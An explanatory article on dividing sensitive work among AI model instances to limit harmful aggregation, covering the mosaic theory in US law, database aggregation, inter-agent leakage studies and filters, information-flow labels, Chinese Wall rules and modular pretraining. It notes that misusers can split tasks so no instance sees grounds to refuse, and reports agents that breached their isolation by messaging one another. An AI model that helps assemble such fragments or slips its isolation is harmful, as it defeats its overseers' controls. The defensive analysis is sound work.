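# Splitting sensitive tasks across AI model instances to limit harmful aggregation of information

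## What does it mean to split a sensitive task among AI instances?

Splitting a sensitive task means dividing work that is dangerous only as a whole among several running copies of an AI model, so that no copy has enough information to do the harm or learn the secret. Armies and intelligence services have long done this with people, giving each participant only the information their part of the work requires, a practice called compartmentalisation. Language models make it easy, because a company can start a fresh copy for every small job and discard it afterwards. The amount of protection depends on what the separate parts reveal and who can collect them.

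### Instances, deployments, accounts and orchestrators

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training fixes. A model instance is one running copy of the model with its own context, which consists of the instructions, documents, messages and tool results it has been given. The instance can read only what is in that context. Two instances of one model therefore have the same knowledge from training but no access to each other's current work. For example, both will give similar answers about how transformers fail. But if only one is given a confidential inspection report, the other cannot read it unless a person or a program copies the text across or both instances can open the same files.

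Splitting a task is possible because each instance has its own context. The instances' shared training makes splitting less effective, since an instance can sometimes use general knowledge of the subject to guess the contents of a document it never received.

A deployment is a model as offered to a set of users, with its own tools, data and access rules. A hospital's records assistant and a retailer's chatbot may run on identical weights and still be separate deployments. An account is the identity under which a provider logs and bills requests. Accounts correspond only loosely to people. One person may hold several accounts, a whole office may share one, and one employee may start hundreds of instances from a single account. Separation at one level therefore guarantees little at another, because two instances may read the same database and the results from two accounts may go to the same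 person.

The orchestrator is the person or program that divides the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. It usually has the whole task at the start and the whole result at the end, so splitting the task shifts the need for trust to the orchestrator but doesn't remove it. An aggregator is any person, organisation or AI system that collects the parts and tries to reconstruct the whole. This definition includes the orchestrator, which has permission to reconstruct the whole.

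### A power company's three tables

Suppose a power company uses AI instances for its maintenance paperwork. It keeps three tables: the locations of its substations, lines and transformers, the defects its inspectors have reported, and how long each repair takes, which depends mostly on spare parts and crews. All three are in routine use. Drivers need the locations, engineers work through the defect reports every day, and the purchasing department relies on the repair times.

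Someone who joins the tables by asset number can rank the company's most damaging potential failures, which no table shows on its own. The defect reports indicate which equipment is more likely to fail, the repair times indicate how long an outage would last, and the locations indicate who would lose power. A saboteur would want this ranking, but so would the company's own planners, because it shows them what to fix first.

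The obvious safeguard is to give each table to a different instance, so that one plans the crews' routes, another summarises defects and a third schedules parts. Each can do its job, and none has the data for the full ranking. But each instance still holds a fragment, a part that is meaningful by itself and so reveals something about the whole. The shares in a cryptographic secret-sharing scheme, by contrast, reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. The defect reports show which assets are in bad condition, and the instance that summarises them has probably learned in training that a large transformer takes longer to replace than a fuse. That is enough to produce a crude ranking without the other tables.

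### The mosaic effect and American secrecy law

Combining the three tables is an example of the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that are harmless separately reveal something sensitive together. The idea comes from intelligence analysis, and *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation* (2012) traces how it entered American courts. A federal appeals court gave an early statement of it in 1972, when it restrained a former CIA employee from publishing an exposé of the agency. The judges reasoned that a detail that looks trivial to an uninformed reader may matter a great deal to someone who knows the wider context. According to a later opinion by Senior Circuit Judge Williams, William Webster, then director of the FBI, published an article on the theory in 1982 and described a test the bureau had run called "Operation Mosaic". Webster was concerned about innocuous-looking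 material that agencies had released under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records.

President Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, allowed officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compilation reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. As with any secret, the information must belong to the government or be under its control, and it must fall into one of eight categories, one of which covers vulnerabilities of infrastructure relating to national security. An authorised official must also expect damage from disclosure and be able to identify or describe it. Presidents Trump and Biden retained the order, according to the training slides in the Department of Justice's *National Security Classification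 And Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act*.

A private power company's tables would mostly fall outside the order, since the government neither owns nor controls them. The second condition is still a good first test for anyone who proposes to split a task. The ranking passes it because it appears in none of the tables. But if an inspector has written in a defect report that losing this one transformer would black out the town for months, a single item reveals the sensitive fact, and dividing the tables won't protect it. The company has to guard or edit the report itself.

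American lawyers distinguish two situations that are easy to confuse. The Department of Justice, which publishes a guide to the Freedom of Information Act for federal agencies, uses "compilation" for combining items that the government itself holds, and "mosaic" for combining those items with information that is already public. The slides illustrate the difference with two invented officials. In the compilation example, an intern named Ignacio gathers unclassified data on international terrorism into a report, and his superiors notice that the arrangement reveals trends that would be harmful to publish. In the mosaic example, Faisal, who processes public requests for records, is about to release a log of tracking numbers that contain dates and geographic abbreviations. The log isn't sensitive even as a whole, but it occurs to him that a reader could combine it with public material to complete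 a picture.

Courts have accepted both arguments. In one case in the Department of Justice guide, a judge found in 1999 that safety manuals and layout plans for nuclear facilities could together reveal sensitive aspects of operations. A 2017 case concerned an alphabetical list of countries from which the State Department had removed an entry. The department argued successfully that a reader who knew American diplomacy well could use the gap's position in the list to predict, with a high degree of certainty, which country was missing.

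For the power company, Faisal's problem is the harder one. Anyone can see a substation from the road, and public maps show many of them. Even if the company withholds its location table from the people who read defect reports, they may be able to look up the locations. Auxiliary information is what an aggregator already knows or can look up elsewhere, and the defender usually can't list all of it.

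### The objection that the logic has no limit

In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) treated the theory as uncontroversial when it simply describes how insignificant information can become significant when combined with other information. It becomes controversial when a government uses it as an argument for withholding records, silencing people who would otherwise have a right to speak, or collecting information that citizens would otherwise keep confidential.

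The problem is that almost any piece of information could be part of some mosaic. David Pozen, then a law student, argued in 2005 that the theory is inherently prone to abuse, an argument he also made on WNYC Studios' radio piece *Sum of Its Parts*. In more than thirty years of Freedom of Information cases, he had found only one court that rejected an agency's mosaic defence. Some of these defences may have succeeded because they were sound, but judges also demanded very little of the agencies. The Department of Justice slides quote a 2007 appeals ruling that requires little more from an agency than "a plausible assertion that information is properly classified".

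After the attacks of September 2001, the US government closed a class of deportation hearings to the public, partly arguing that terrorists might piece together small details from them. One of the detainees had worked in the refrigerated-snack business in Paterson, New Jersey, and The Nation's *Letter From Newark* mocked the idea that his career could be one of those details. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati ruled against the blanket closure in 2002. It accepted that this mosaic risk might exist, but found that speculation about it could not justify such a broad restriction, and noted that the same argument could close any public hearing, including criminal trials. The appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed, and the Supreme Court declined to settle the conflict, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press recounts.

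A question about how long a transformer takes to replace could come from a purchasing clerk or a saboteur, and an AI provider that refused every fragment that might belong to some harmful whole would refuse most ordinary work. Obama's order partly limits similar overreach in classification by requiring that officials be able to describe the damage from disclosure and leave information unclassified when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. These limits seem weak in practice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) reports 49 million derivative classification decisions (decisions that carry an existing classification over into new documents) for 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, and describes overclassification as rampant. That total covers every ground for classification, so it doesn't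 measure how often officials abuse the compilation rule.

Still, the order's approach is the right one for splitting tasks. The power company should first name the fact it wants to protect, here the ranking, and then work out which combinations of parts would reveal it. Without a named fact, the concern that someone might combine a document with something else applies to every document the company owns.

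### Aggregation and inference in databases

Computer scientists ran into the same problem in the 1980s, when they were designing multilevel databases for the US military. Such a database holds records at several classification levels and shows each user only the records that their clearance permits. The system checks items one at a time. The aggregation problem arises when a collection deserves a higher level than anything in it. Write L(x) for the level of an item x, and suppose that the levels run in a single order from unclassified to top secret. There is an aggregation problem whenever

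L({x₁, …, xₙ}) > max(L(x₁), …, L(xₙ)).

A user who is allowed to read x₁ and x₂ individually can collect both, pass every check, and end up with combined information they are not allowed to have.

Thomas Hinke, in *Inference Aggregation Detection in Database Management Systems* (1988), distinguished two forms of aggregation. In cardinality aggregation, the items are all of one kind and the risk comes from how many are collected. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, whose entries are harmless individually but together reveal the agency's size and structure. In inference aggregation, items of different kinds together reveal a sensitive connection. Hinke proposed drawing the database as a network of relationships and searching for indirect paths between two things whose direct connection is secret. In the power company's data, that path is easy to find because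 it runs through the asset number that all three tables share.

Teresa Lunt, in *Aggregation and Inference* (1989), argued that many supposed aggregation problems arise because the association between items is sensitive, and that a designer can solve them by classifying the association and leaving the items unclassified. The company could, for instance, give each asset a different code in each table and restrict access to the list that matches the codes. This might work well against someone who has only the codes, but less well if a defect report describes the site in enough detail for a reader to recognise it. It does not help with the telephone directory, which is sensitive because of the number of entries and has no hidden link to protect.

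Inference is a different problem from aggregation, although the two often occur together. In inference, a user can work out a particular protected fact from answers they are allowed to have. InventiveHQ's *How to Detect Database Inference and Aggregation Attacks* gives the example of a department whose ten engineers earn $95,000 on average, while the nine men among them average $94,444. A user permitted to query both averages can subtract the men's total of about $850,000 from the department's $950,000 and learn that the only woman earns about $100,000, even though the database never displayed her salary. The system was meant to hide that salary, whereas no entry in the telephone directory is secret.

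The difference affects the choice of defence. A cap on how many entries anyone may collect is a reasonable defence for the directory, but it would not have helped the engineer, since two answers were enough. The power company's ranking is closer to her case, because an aggregator needs only a few matching rows from each table to learn that a particular substation is in trouble.

### Four opponents

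Whether a split protects the ranking depends on which of four opponents is trying to get it. A scheme that works well against one can be useless against another.

The weakest opponent is a single instance, or the operator who runs it and can read its context. The instance that summarises defects might send its notes to the wrong person, or the contractor who administers it might be dishonest. Splitting works best in this case because it limits the loss to one table, plus whatever the opponent can fill in from general knowledge.

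If the three maintenance instances collude by pooling what they know, they can reconstruct the join. A shared folder, a message channel left open, or a conversation among the three operators would be enough. A designer therefore has to state how many parts one party can obtain before it can work out the protected fact. In the simple three-table split, two tables already give a good part of the ranking.

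A user who receives answers from all the instances can combine them. For example, a maintenance planner with access to all three assistants can ask each about the same substation and write the answers down side by side. Splitting alone does almost nothing to prevent this, even if the instances exchange no information. Protection has to come from limits on what the answers contain or on who may ask all three. The orchestrator is in the same position as this user whenever it can read the results it assembles.

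An outsider with auxiliary information might obtain only one part, such as a leaked batch of defect reports, and fill in the rest from public maps and trade knowledge of repair times. This outsider can be a greater threat than colluding instances that hold more of the company's parts. For example, a retired engineer may infer more from one table than three instances can from all of theirs, if the tables use codes that the engineer can decipher and the instances can't.

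### Who is doing the splitting

All of this assumes that the task is split by a defender, a company dividing its own data so that nobody without permission can put the ranking together. A misuser can also split a task, so that no instance sees its purpose. Both give each of several instances a narrow part of one task. The defender wants to stop an aggregator from reconstructing the whole, whereas the misuser is the aggregator, gets every answer back, and needs to reconstruct it.

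The company and the misuser also have different reasons for limiting what each instance sees. The company wants to prevent leaks, while the misuser wants to hide anything that would give an instance grounds to refuse. A defender's split can hide those grounds too, as a side effect. A provider that sees only a request to summarise twelve defect reports may be unable to tell which of the two sent it.

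## How can a task be divided among instances, and what keeps them apart?

A defender can divide a task by data, so that each instance reads one table; by step, so that each performs one operation; or by abstraction, so that later instances receive only the scores or summaries that earlier ones produce. With any of these methods, somebody still ends up with the assembled result. The instances stay separate only if something controls what passes between them.

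### The ranking, divided three ways

Suppose the power company's planners want the ranking itself. A simple way to calculate it is to give each piece of equipment i a score

sᵢ = pᵢ × dᵢ × nᵢ,

where pᵢ is the chance that the equipment fails within a year, dᵢ is the number of days a repair would take, and nᵢ is the number of customers without power in the meantime. The defect reports supply p, the repair table supplies d, and the locations supply n. A transformer with a one-in-ten chance of failing, a 200-day repair and 9,000 customers scores 180,000. A fuse with an even chance of failing, a one-day repair and 400 customers scores 200.

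When the task is divided by data, each instance reads one table, as before, and returns one column of numbers, listed by asset number. A fourth party receives all three columns, multiplies them, and therefore has the ranking.

A task can also be divided by step. One instance extracts the numbers from the documents, another matches the rows that belong to the same asset, another multiplies, and the last sorts the scores and writes the report. The multiplying instance may have no information about what its numbers measure. But the extracting instance has all three tables and the matching instance has the joined rows, so either could produce the ranking alone. Dividing by step hides the purpose of the work better than it hides the data, so it helps little when the data needs protecting.

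Under abstraction, one instance per table reads the raw records, converts each number to a band from 1 to 5, and replaces the asset number with a code. A later instance receives rows such as "K27: failure 4, repair 5, customers 5" and ranks the codes. It can identify K27 as the worst case, but not what K27 is or where it stands. But the codes have to match across the three tables, so someone must keep the list that assigns them, and anyone with that list can turn the ranked codes back into addresses.

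| Division | Who takes part | What it reads | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| By data | Locations instance | Sites and the customers they serve | Which sites matter to the most people |
| | Defects instance | Inspectors' reports | Which equipment is in bad condition, and a crude ranking |
| | Repairs instance | Repair times and spare parts | Which losses would last longest |
| | Assembler | All three columns | The full ranking |
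| By step | Extracting instance | All three tables | The full ranking |
| | Matching instance | The joined rows | The full ranking |
| | Multiplying instance | Unlabelled numbers | The spread of the scores |
| | Sorting instance | Scores and asset numbers | The full ranking |
| By abstraction | Three scoring instances | One table each | The same as the single-table instances above |
| | Ranking instance | Codes and bands | How bad the worst cases are, without their names |
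| | Holder of the code list | The list and the ranked codes | The full ranking |

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Task Architecture*, a piece of online fiction written as a design document, carries abstraction further. In the story, the AI worker that evaluates a company for a possible purchase receives only financial ratios, a market score and some yes-or-no warnings, and never sees the accounts or the company's name. In another design, one worker writes a formula without seeing any numbers, and a different worker applies it. The power company could copy this design quite easily by having an instance write the scoring formula and an ordinary program run it on the tables.

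In the story, a worker can still piece together a target if it calculates ratios, market scores and legal warnings in three separate jobs that happen to concern the same company. The story's fictional remedies include never giving one worker two parts of the same job, releasing related parts at different times, mixing in decoys, and wiping the workers' memories. With fresh AI instances, wiping memories takes almost no effort unless someone has connected them to a shared memory.

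### Who holds the assembled result

Every division in the table has at least one row that ends in the full ranking. This is the orchestrator problem, and a cleverer division can't remove it as long as the planners want a ranking. The company can choose what assembles the ranking, and ordinary code is usually a better choice than another model instance, because a program that multiplies three columns has no general knowledge to fill gaps with. The program's administrator can still read its files.

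Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, written for the security firm NCC Group, describes a structure of this kind. His concern is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone has planted in a document. He arranges instances of one model in a tree. At the root, an orchestrator reads the user's request and a list of recently run instances, then chooses which instance should do the job. The instances at the ends of the branches each have one narrow function. Data flows only down the tree, so these instances receive nothing from one another, and the orchestrator never reads their output. Ordinary code collects that output and returns it to the user.

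The design keeps both hostile text and the company's secrets away from the orchestrator. If the orchestrator assigns the three jobs without reading the results, it doesn't learn the ranking, which then exists only in the code that joins the columns and on the planner's screen. Brauchler warns that the root remains a single point of failure, since anyone who controls something it reads can use every function below it. At the power company, such an attacker might order all three jobs and have the results sent to the wrong place.

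When data has to move from a less trusted instance to a more trusted one, he recommends converting it to a safe type, such as an integer or an item from a fixed list, and having code check it. This works against planted instructions because an integer can't contain one, but the content can still be harmful to disclose. For example, a repair time of 200 days is an integer, but it is also one of the three inputs to the ranking.

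The company could avoid writing down the ranking by having the program hide the scores and issue one work order at a time, so that a crew knows only the next day's job. Someone who collected the orders for a year would still see roughly which equipment the company considered most urgent.

### The channels between instances

Separate contexts keep two instances apart only as long as no text passes between them. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) monitored seven channels between AI agents, which are model instances that can use tools and message each other. These channels were the final answer, messages between agents, the arguments an agent passes to a tool, the results the tool returns, shared memory, visible reasoning and logs, and files the agents create.

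Messages are the most obvious way for information to pass between instances. When the defects instance asks the purchasing instance for a new part, it may add that the old one is leaking oil and won't last the summer, although purchasing needs only the part number and a date. Instances can also reveal information when questioned. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that agents revealed the protected fact in 25.9% of turns where one asked another to confirm a specific value, compared with less than 3% for every other kind of exchange.

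Shared memory is a store that several instances can read and write, and it outlasts them. A note that the defects instance writes in March may be read in June by a route-planning instance that nobody had foreseen. Tool arguments are easier to overlook because filling them in looks like completing a form. A booking system needs an asset number and a time, but the agent may put the reason for the visit in the comments field. Across the eight software frameworks that Ogundoyin and Ikram compared, tool arguments and tool results had the highest leakage rates, and final answers had far lower rates. A company that checks only the answers its staff receive would therefore miss much of the leakage. In AgentLeak, an earlier benchmark that Ogundoyin and Ikram cite, checking only the output missed 41.7% of violations.

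Logs can bring separated information back together even when every instance works as intended. Developers often record the steps of every instance in one file to find faults. An administrator without permission to open the three tables may then be able to read extracts from all of them in that file.

The seven channels don't include the provider's own records. If all three instances run on one provider's servers, the provider processes all three tables, however carefully the company keeps the contexts apart. What the provider retains depends on its terms. Spreading the work over several providers would give each only a fragment, and running a model on the company's own machines would remove the outside party.

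A designer can also overlook a channel between instances. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a July 2026 evaluation.

### How the arrangement decides who receives a value

An engineer's instance may have legitimate access to the information that a transformer is failing, but it should not pass that information to an instance that isn't authorized to have it. Whether it can do so depends on which instances the designer has connected.

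Ogundoyin and Ikram tested this with 485 scenarios from the AgentLeak benchmark, drawn from corporate, financial, medical and legal work. Each scenario has a protected fact and rules about who may receive it. They ran every scenario in six arrangements: the two original agents alone, a coordinator with six workers, a hierarchy of seven agents on three levels, and groups of four, seven and ten agents that could all message one another. The added agents were not permitted to receive the protected fact.

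The share of scenarios with some unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the recipients changed. With no attacker involved, the fact reached one of the added agents in 35% of scenarios with a coordinator and six workers, in 44% to 46% with the fully connected groups, and in 50% with the hierarchy. The highest figure, with an attacker inside the system, was 52.2%. The two-agent arrangement scores 0% only because it has no added agents, so the rise from zero is partly a matter of definition. The exposure still matters, because nobody had asked for the fact to go to the added agents.

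Hierarchies did worst in those figures, which come from one model, Qwen3-32B, and one framework, LangGraph, the software that starts the agents and passes information between them. The ranking changed under another framework, AutoGen, where the hierarchy exposed the fact to added agents in only 24.7% of scenarios, fewer than the fully connected groups. Intermediate agents may explain the difference. In the AutoGen traces, exposure fell from 34.0% to 2.8% when the fact had to pass through an intermediate agent to reach a newcomer, probably because each agent had to repeat the fact in its own message and often didn't. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read, and there exposure did not fall with an intermediate agent (55.9% without one and 60.3% with one). Asif and Amiri have derived a formal limit on leakage through a chain of agents, but in practice information may not follow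 the planned chain.

The choice of model also mattered. In the larger arrangements, GPT-5-mini exposed the fact to newcomers in 57% to 66% of scenarios and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9% to 12%. In the hierarchy, Gemini rarely forwarded account numbers or dates of birth, but it passed on internal notes in 36.4% of cases. An inspector's remarks about a transformer are much more like internal notes than account numbers, so the lower average is little reassurance for the power company.

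### Sanitising for each recipient

Deleting every sensitive value from every message is a crude way to stop forwarding, because it would also remove the defect reports that the engineer's instance needs. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter called RECONS that decides separately for each recipient whether to delete a value.

RECONS first detects protected values, using pattern matching for things like telephone numbers and a language model for facts that can be worded in many ways. It then looks up whether the recipient may have each value and, if not, changes the value before delivery. The filter replaces an account number with an encrypted number in the same format and a name with a consistent pseudonym, and it rewrites a revealing sentence to be vaguer or deletes it. For example, the engineer's instance could receive a message about a leaking transformer intact, while the route-planning instance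 receives only a request for a visit.

After adjusting the filter on 80 scenarios, Ogundoyin and Ikram tested it on the remaining 405, which contained 34,884 occurrences of protected values. They measured how many forbidden and how many permitted values got through.

| Method | Forbidden values that got through | Permitted values that survived |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio, a standard filter that ignores the recipient | 35.5% | 34.7% |
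| Deleting every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

The 0.0% in the first row is odd, since a permitted value that no filter touches should reach its recipient. The comparison between RECONS and blanket deletion is also based on few cases, as only 303 of the occurrences were permitted, and they came from 10 of the 405 scenarios.

Checking the recipient seems to have contributed less than the table suggests. When Ogundoyin and Ikram replaced that check with a fixed list of releasable fields, the same for every recipient, leakage rose only from 29.25% to 29.81% and all permitted values remained. Most of the advantage over blanket deletion therefore came from having a list of permitted disclosures. The benchmark permits so few disclosures that a recipient check has little chance to help. The check would probably matter more in a company where some staff may see a given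 table and others may not, but this has not been tested.

Detection was the larger weakness, since RECONS had never flagged 95.5% of the forbidden values that got past it. It most often missed facts whose sensitivity depends on context. Of those, 55.7% got through, compared with 23.3% of values with a fixed format. At the power company, it would catch asset numbers more reliably than a remark that something won't last the summer.

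The test of the filter also did not cover collusion. In a separate check, Ogundoyin and Ikram found no confirmed case in which two agents could together recover a protected fact that neither had. But their protected facts were single items, such as a diagnosis or an account balance, while the ranking exists only once someone joins the tables. A filter that approves each column for its recipient would not prevent the join.

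### Sending the minimum, with conditions attached

RECONS cleans up a message that an agent has already written. Minimum-necessary communication starts earlier, with what the recipient needs to do its job. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of arranging a meeting. One agent knows when a person is free and why they are busy at other times, but the coordinating agent needs only one workable time. Deleting the word "medical" from the full calendar may not hide the reason, because a regular pattern of absences can still suggest it.

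In one system, the application's developers write a contract for each kind of disclosure. The contract states the purpose, the recipient, the permitted fields, how long the information remains valid, where the recipient may forward it, and whether anyone may store it in memory. The system then prepares several versions of the message, such as a full explanation, an edited summary and a bare result. It discards those that break the contract or contain too little information for the job, and sends the remaining version with the lowest estimated risk.

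After delivery, a separate program called a reference monitor enforces the contract by checking every attempt to forward, log, store or retrieve the message. A summary of the message inherits the same conditions or stricter ones, so an agent can't get around the contract by paraphrasing. For the power company, a contract might let the defects instance send purchasing a part number and a date for use in one exchange, and forbid forwarding or storing them.

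Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios from a coordination benchmark on each of three models, for 600 runs per method. To measure leakage, they had five automated attackers guess the private fact, first from the public result alone and then with the internal messages, tool calls, logs and memory as well. The leakage score is how much this internal record raised the accuracy of the most successful attacker. It was 32.6 percentage points when agents shared information freely and 3.5 points under the contracts. Task success also rose under the contracts, from 37.3% to 56.7%, perhaps because shorter messages were less likely to confuse these models. The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are all small and were old by 2026, and a stronger model might gain less.

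Most of that reduction came from brevity, since a comparison method that sent only a short receipt, without contracts, also scored 3.5 points. The contracts mattered after delivery. In another test, Xu and colleagues kept the text identical and attempted forbidden uses of it, such as forwarding it, storing it or retrieving it after it had expired. When the system only rewrote messages, 99.9% of the violations succeeded, because rewriting does nothing to block them. With contracts, 0.4% succeeded, and 99.6% of legitimate deliveries still arrived. A plain reference monitor did almost as well, at 0.8%, but it had let agents send far too much, with a leakage score of 24.6 points, so a company would want both short messages and a monitor.

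Xu and colleagues also tried a running budget that limits what a series of messages may reveal in total. It reduced the leakage score to 2.6 points but also reduced the number of completed tasks.

For some jobs, no short message is safe, because the recipient needs evidence drawn from the private facts. In 400 such cases, free sharing exposed forbidden information 58.4% of the time. The most protective version of the system reduced this to 1.6% by handing 41.6% of the cases to a trusted broker, which does the private calculation and returns only the permitted result. The broker sees the private facts, so it poses the same problem as the orchestrator, but the company may be better able to guard it.

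The scheme depends on developers writing good contracts and on every channel passing through the monitor. The scheme chooses the least risky version it is given, but the developers may have missed a better one.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and works out the label of anything derived from it. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use a label with two parts, a set R of permitted readers and a level of trust t. When an agent combines two pieces of information, the result has the label

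(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

When an agent combines two pieces of information, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy piece. An agent's permissions can therefore only shrink as it reads. Suppose the route planner may read locations, the engineer may read defects, and the maintenance planner may read everything. A text that draws on both the location and defect tables may then go only to the maintenance planner. This restriction applies even if nobody recognises the sensitive sentence in the text, which is an advantage over a filter that misses remarks in prose.

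Before each tool call, APPA works out what the agent's label would become, and afterwards it checks what the tool returned. The earlier check is needed for tools that read and send in one operation. One test tool, for example, reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company. A system that checked only the agent's current label would allow the call, because the agent has not yet read the ledger.

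Labels that can only shrink soon make an agent useless, because reading one restricted document can stop it from writing to anyone. APPA therefore lets the agent start a temporary copy of itself, called a child branch, which reads the document and returns an answer in a form fixed beforehand, such as a yes or no, a number within limits, or an item from a list. The system then discards the copy, and the original keeps its permissions if the company's policy allows the answer through. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that such an answer can still leak a small amount of information. A choice among k possibilities can carry up to log₂ k bits, so a whole number between 1 and 1,000 can carry nearly 10 bits, enough to state a repair time to the day.

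Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes on three recent models and recorded no successful attack in the 1,320 episodes that APPA guarded, with task completion between 64.2% and 91%. The attacks tried to hijack an agent, mostly through planted instructions, so the results give no direct evidence about splitting tasks. APPA's developers ran the tests and configured the competing policies themselves.

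Labels have a more basic limit for the power company. The rule for combining them makes the ranking exactly as restricted as its three tables together, so anyone who may read all three tables may also read the ranking. To prevent this kind of aggregation, the company needs a rule that accounts for what a person has already seen.

### The Chinese Wall rule

David Brewer and Michael Nash presented such a rule in 1989. According to *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024), they took the idea from the Chinese Walls that financial firms use to manage conflicts of interest. The rule groups competing companies into conflict classes and lets a consultant read the files of at most one company in each class. Sandhu's example in *The Chinese Wall Lattice* has two banks, A and B, and two oil companies, X and Y. A new consultant may open any of the four companies' files. Once she has opened bank A's, she can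 no longer open bank B's, but she can still choose either oil company.

A reading rule alone doesn't prevent leaks. Suppose one consultant advises bank A and oil company X, while a colleague advises bank B and oil company X. If the consultant copies bank A's plans into X's file, the colleague can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore added a writing rule, which the University of Texas' *The Chinese Wall Policy* sets out for students. A person may write to a company's file only if they can't read unsanitised information about any other company. The consultant who reads both A and X can then write to neither file. This blocks the leak but makes the rule very restrictive in ordinary work.

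The power company could put its three tables in one conflict class. Each instance could then read only one table, as in the division by data, but with a rule to enforce the separation. The company might want something less rigid. According to *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, a researcher named Lin objected in 1989 that conflicts don't always come in neat groups. Two reviewers may each have a conflict with the same author but none with each other. Similarly, the company might decide to keep defects apart from locations and repair times, but let one instance hold both locations and repair times. It could express this with a list of forbidden pairs, but not with a single conflict class.

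With AI instances, the company also has to decide whose history counts. If the rule applies to each instance separately, a user can ask one about defects, close it, and ask a new one about locations without either instance breaking the rule, because the new one has no history. The rule therefore has to cover everything a person has received, across all instances. In practice, a system can usually record history only by account, which is weaker because one person may have several accounts. The maintenance planner, who needs all three tables, would need an exemption, so the company would have to decide by name who may hold the ranking. An access history also won't show whether someone has looked up the substation on a public map.

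## Can dangerous knowledge be divided among separately trained models?

The filters, labels and access rules that keep instances apart act only on the text an instance reads or sends, not on what its weights already contain. If the power company trains one model on all three of its tables, any instance of that model might be able to repeat a defect report. Similarly, if a general model has learned dangerous virology from the web, every instance of it has that knowledge.

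A developer has to divide the knowledge itself during training. The most thorough way is to train a separate model for each set of permissions, using only the documents that users with those permissions may see. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call this the gold standard, but ten sets of permissions would need ten training runs, which is too expensive for the largest models. Several groups have looked for cheaper ways to get a similar result.

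### Leaving out an expert

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a model from parts that an operator can include or leave out when running it. The model is a mixture of experts, a common design in which each layer contains several blocks of weights, called experts. A small component called a router chooses which experts process each token (a word or piece of a word). Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data. With FlexOlmo, each data owner takes a copy of a shared public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert beside it on private documents. Because every owner trains against the same frozen model, the experts work together when someone combines them later. Each owner shares the expert and its router entry but keeps the documents.

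Shi and colleagues tried this with seven datasets that stood in for private ones, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. The combined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When they left out the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and stayed about as good at everything else. No other weights were trained on the news articles, so leaving out that expert completely removed the articles' influence.

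The power company could train one expert per table and run the route planner's model without the defects expert. The guarantee covers documents but not the facts in them, so the public model may still have learned that a transformer is failing if a local newspaper reported it. Anyone who has an expert's file can also extract some of its training text. When Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 mathematical documents, they recovered 1.6% from a model trained on them and 0.7% from the combined model, compared with 0.1% from a model not trained on them. They recommend an additional privacy technique during training if the documents are sensitive.

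### Confining a topic to removable weights

FlexOlmo requires documents that have already been sorted. Sorting is easy for three company tables but much harder for the web, where a medical article may contain two paragraphs of dangerous biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces selective gradient masking, which tolerates some sorting errors. The method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted topic and sets that part to zero at the end of training.

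A gradient is the adjustment that a piece of training text would make to each weight. When text is labeled "biology", the method discards the adjustments to all weights outside the reserved part, so only the reserved part learns from it. When a classifier assigns the text to another topic with high confidence, the method switches off the reserved part, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. When the label is uncertain, the method trains all the weights as usual.

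Some unrecognised biology in the uncertain text can reach the weights that the developer keeps, but most of it doesn't. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same topic mainly adjusts those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. One model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the removal, it had as much Spanish left as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish it was trained on.

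Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data and seven times as many as for a model treated with RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. Their method used roughly 5% more computation. The models were tiny, with at most 254 million weights, and the researchers present them as a proof of concept.

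Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several topics at once. They trained a model of 800 million weights with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that served as a stand-in for a company's private code. A single training run nearly matched the results of five separately filtered models. An operator could also switch on several modules together without making any of them worse, so four modules give 16 combinations of permissions. For a company with overlapping job roles, this is an advantage over training a separate model for each role.

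When half of the training data had no labels, the modules also removed topics more thoroughly than filtering did. Roland and colleagues scored each removed topic by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on that topic equally well, so a lower score means better removal. The score was 60% with modules and 85% with filtering, and the gap widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Even the lower score is high partly because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English. They tested only text prediction, so the scores don't directly show whether a model could help someone do harm. They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous topic overlaps heavily with a useful one.

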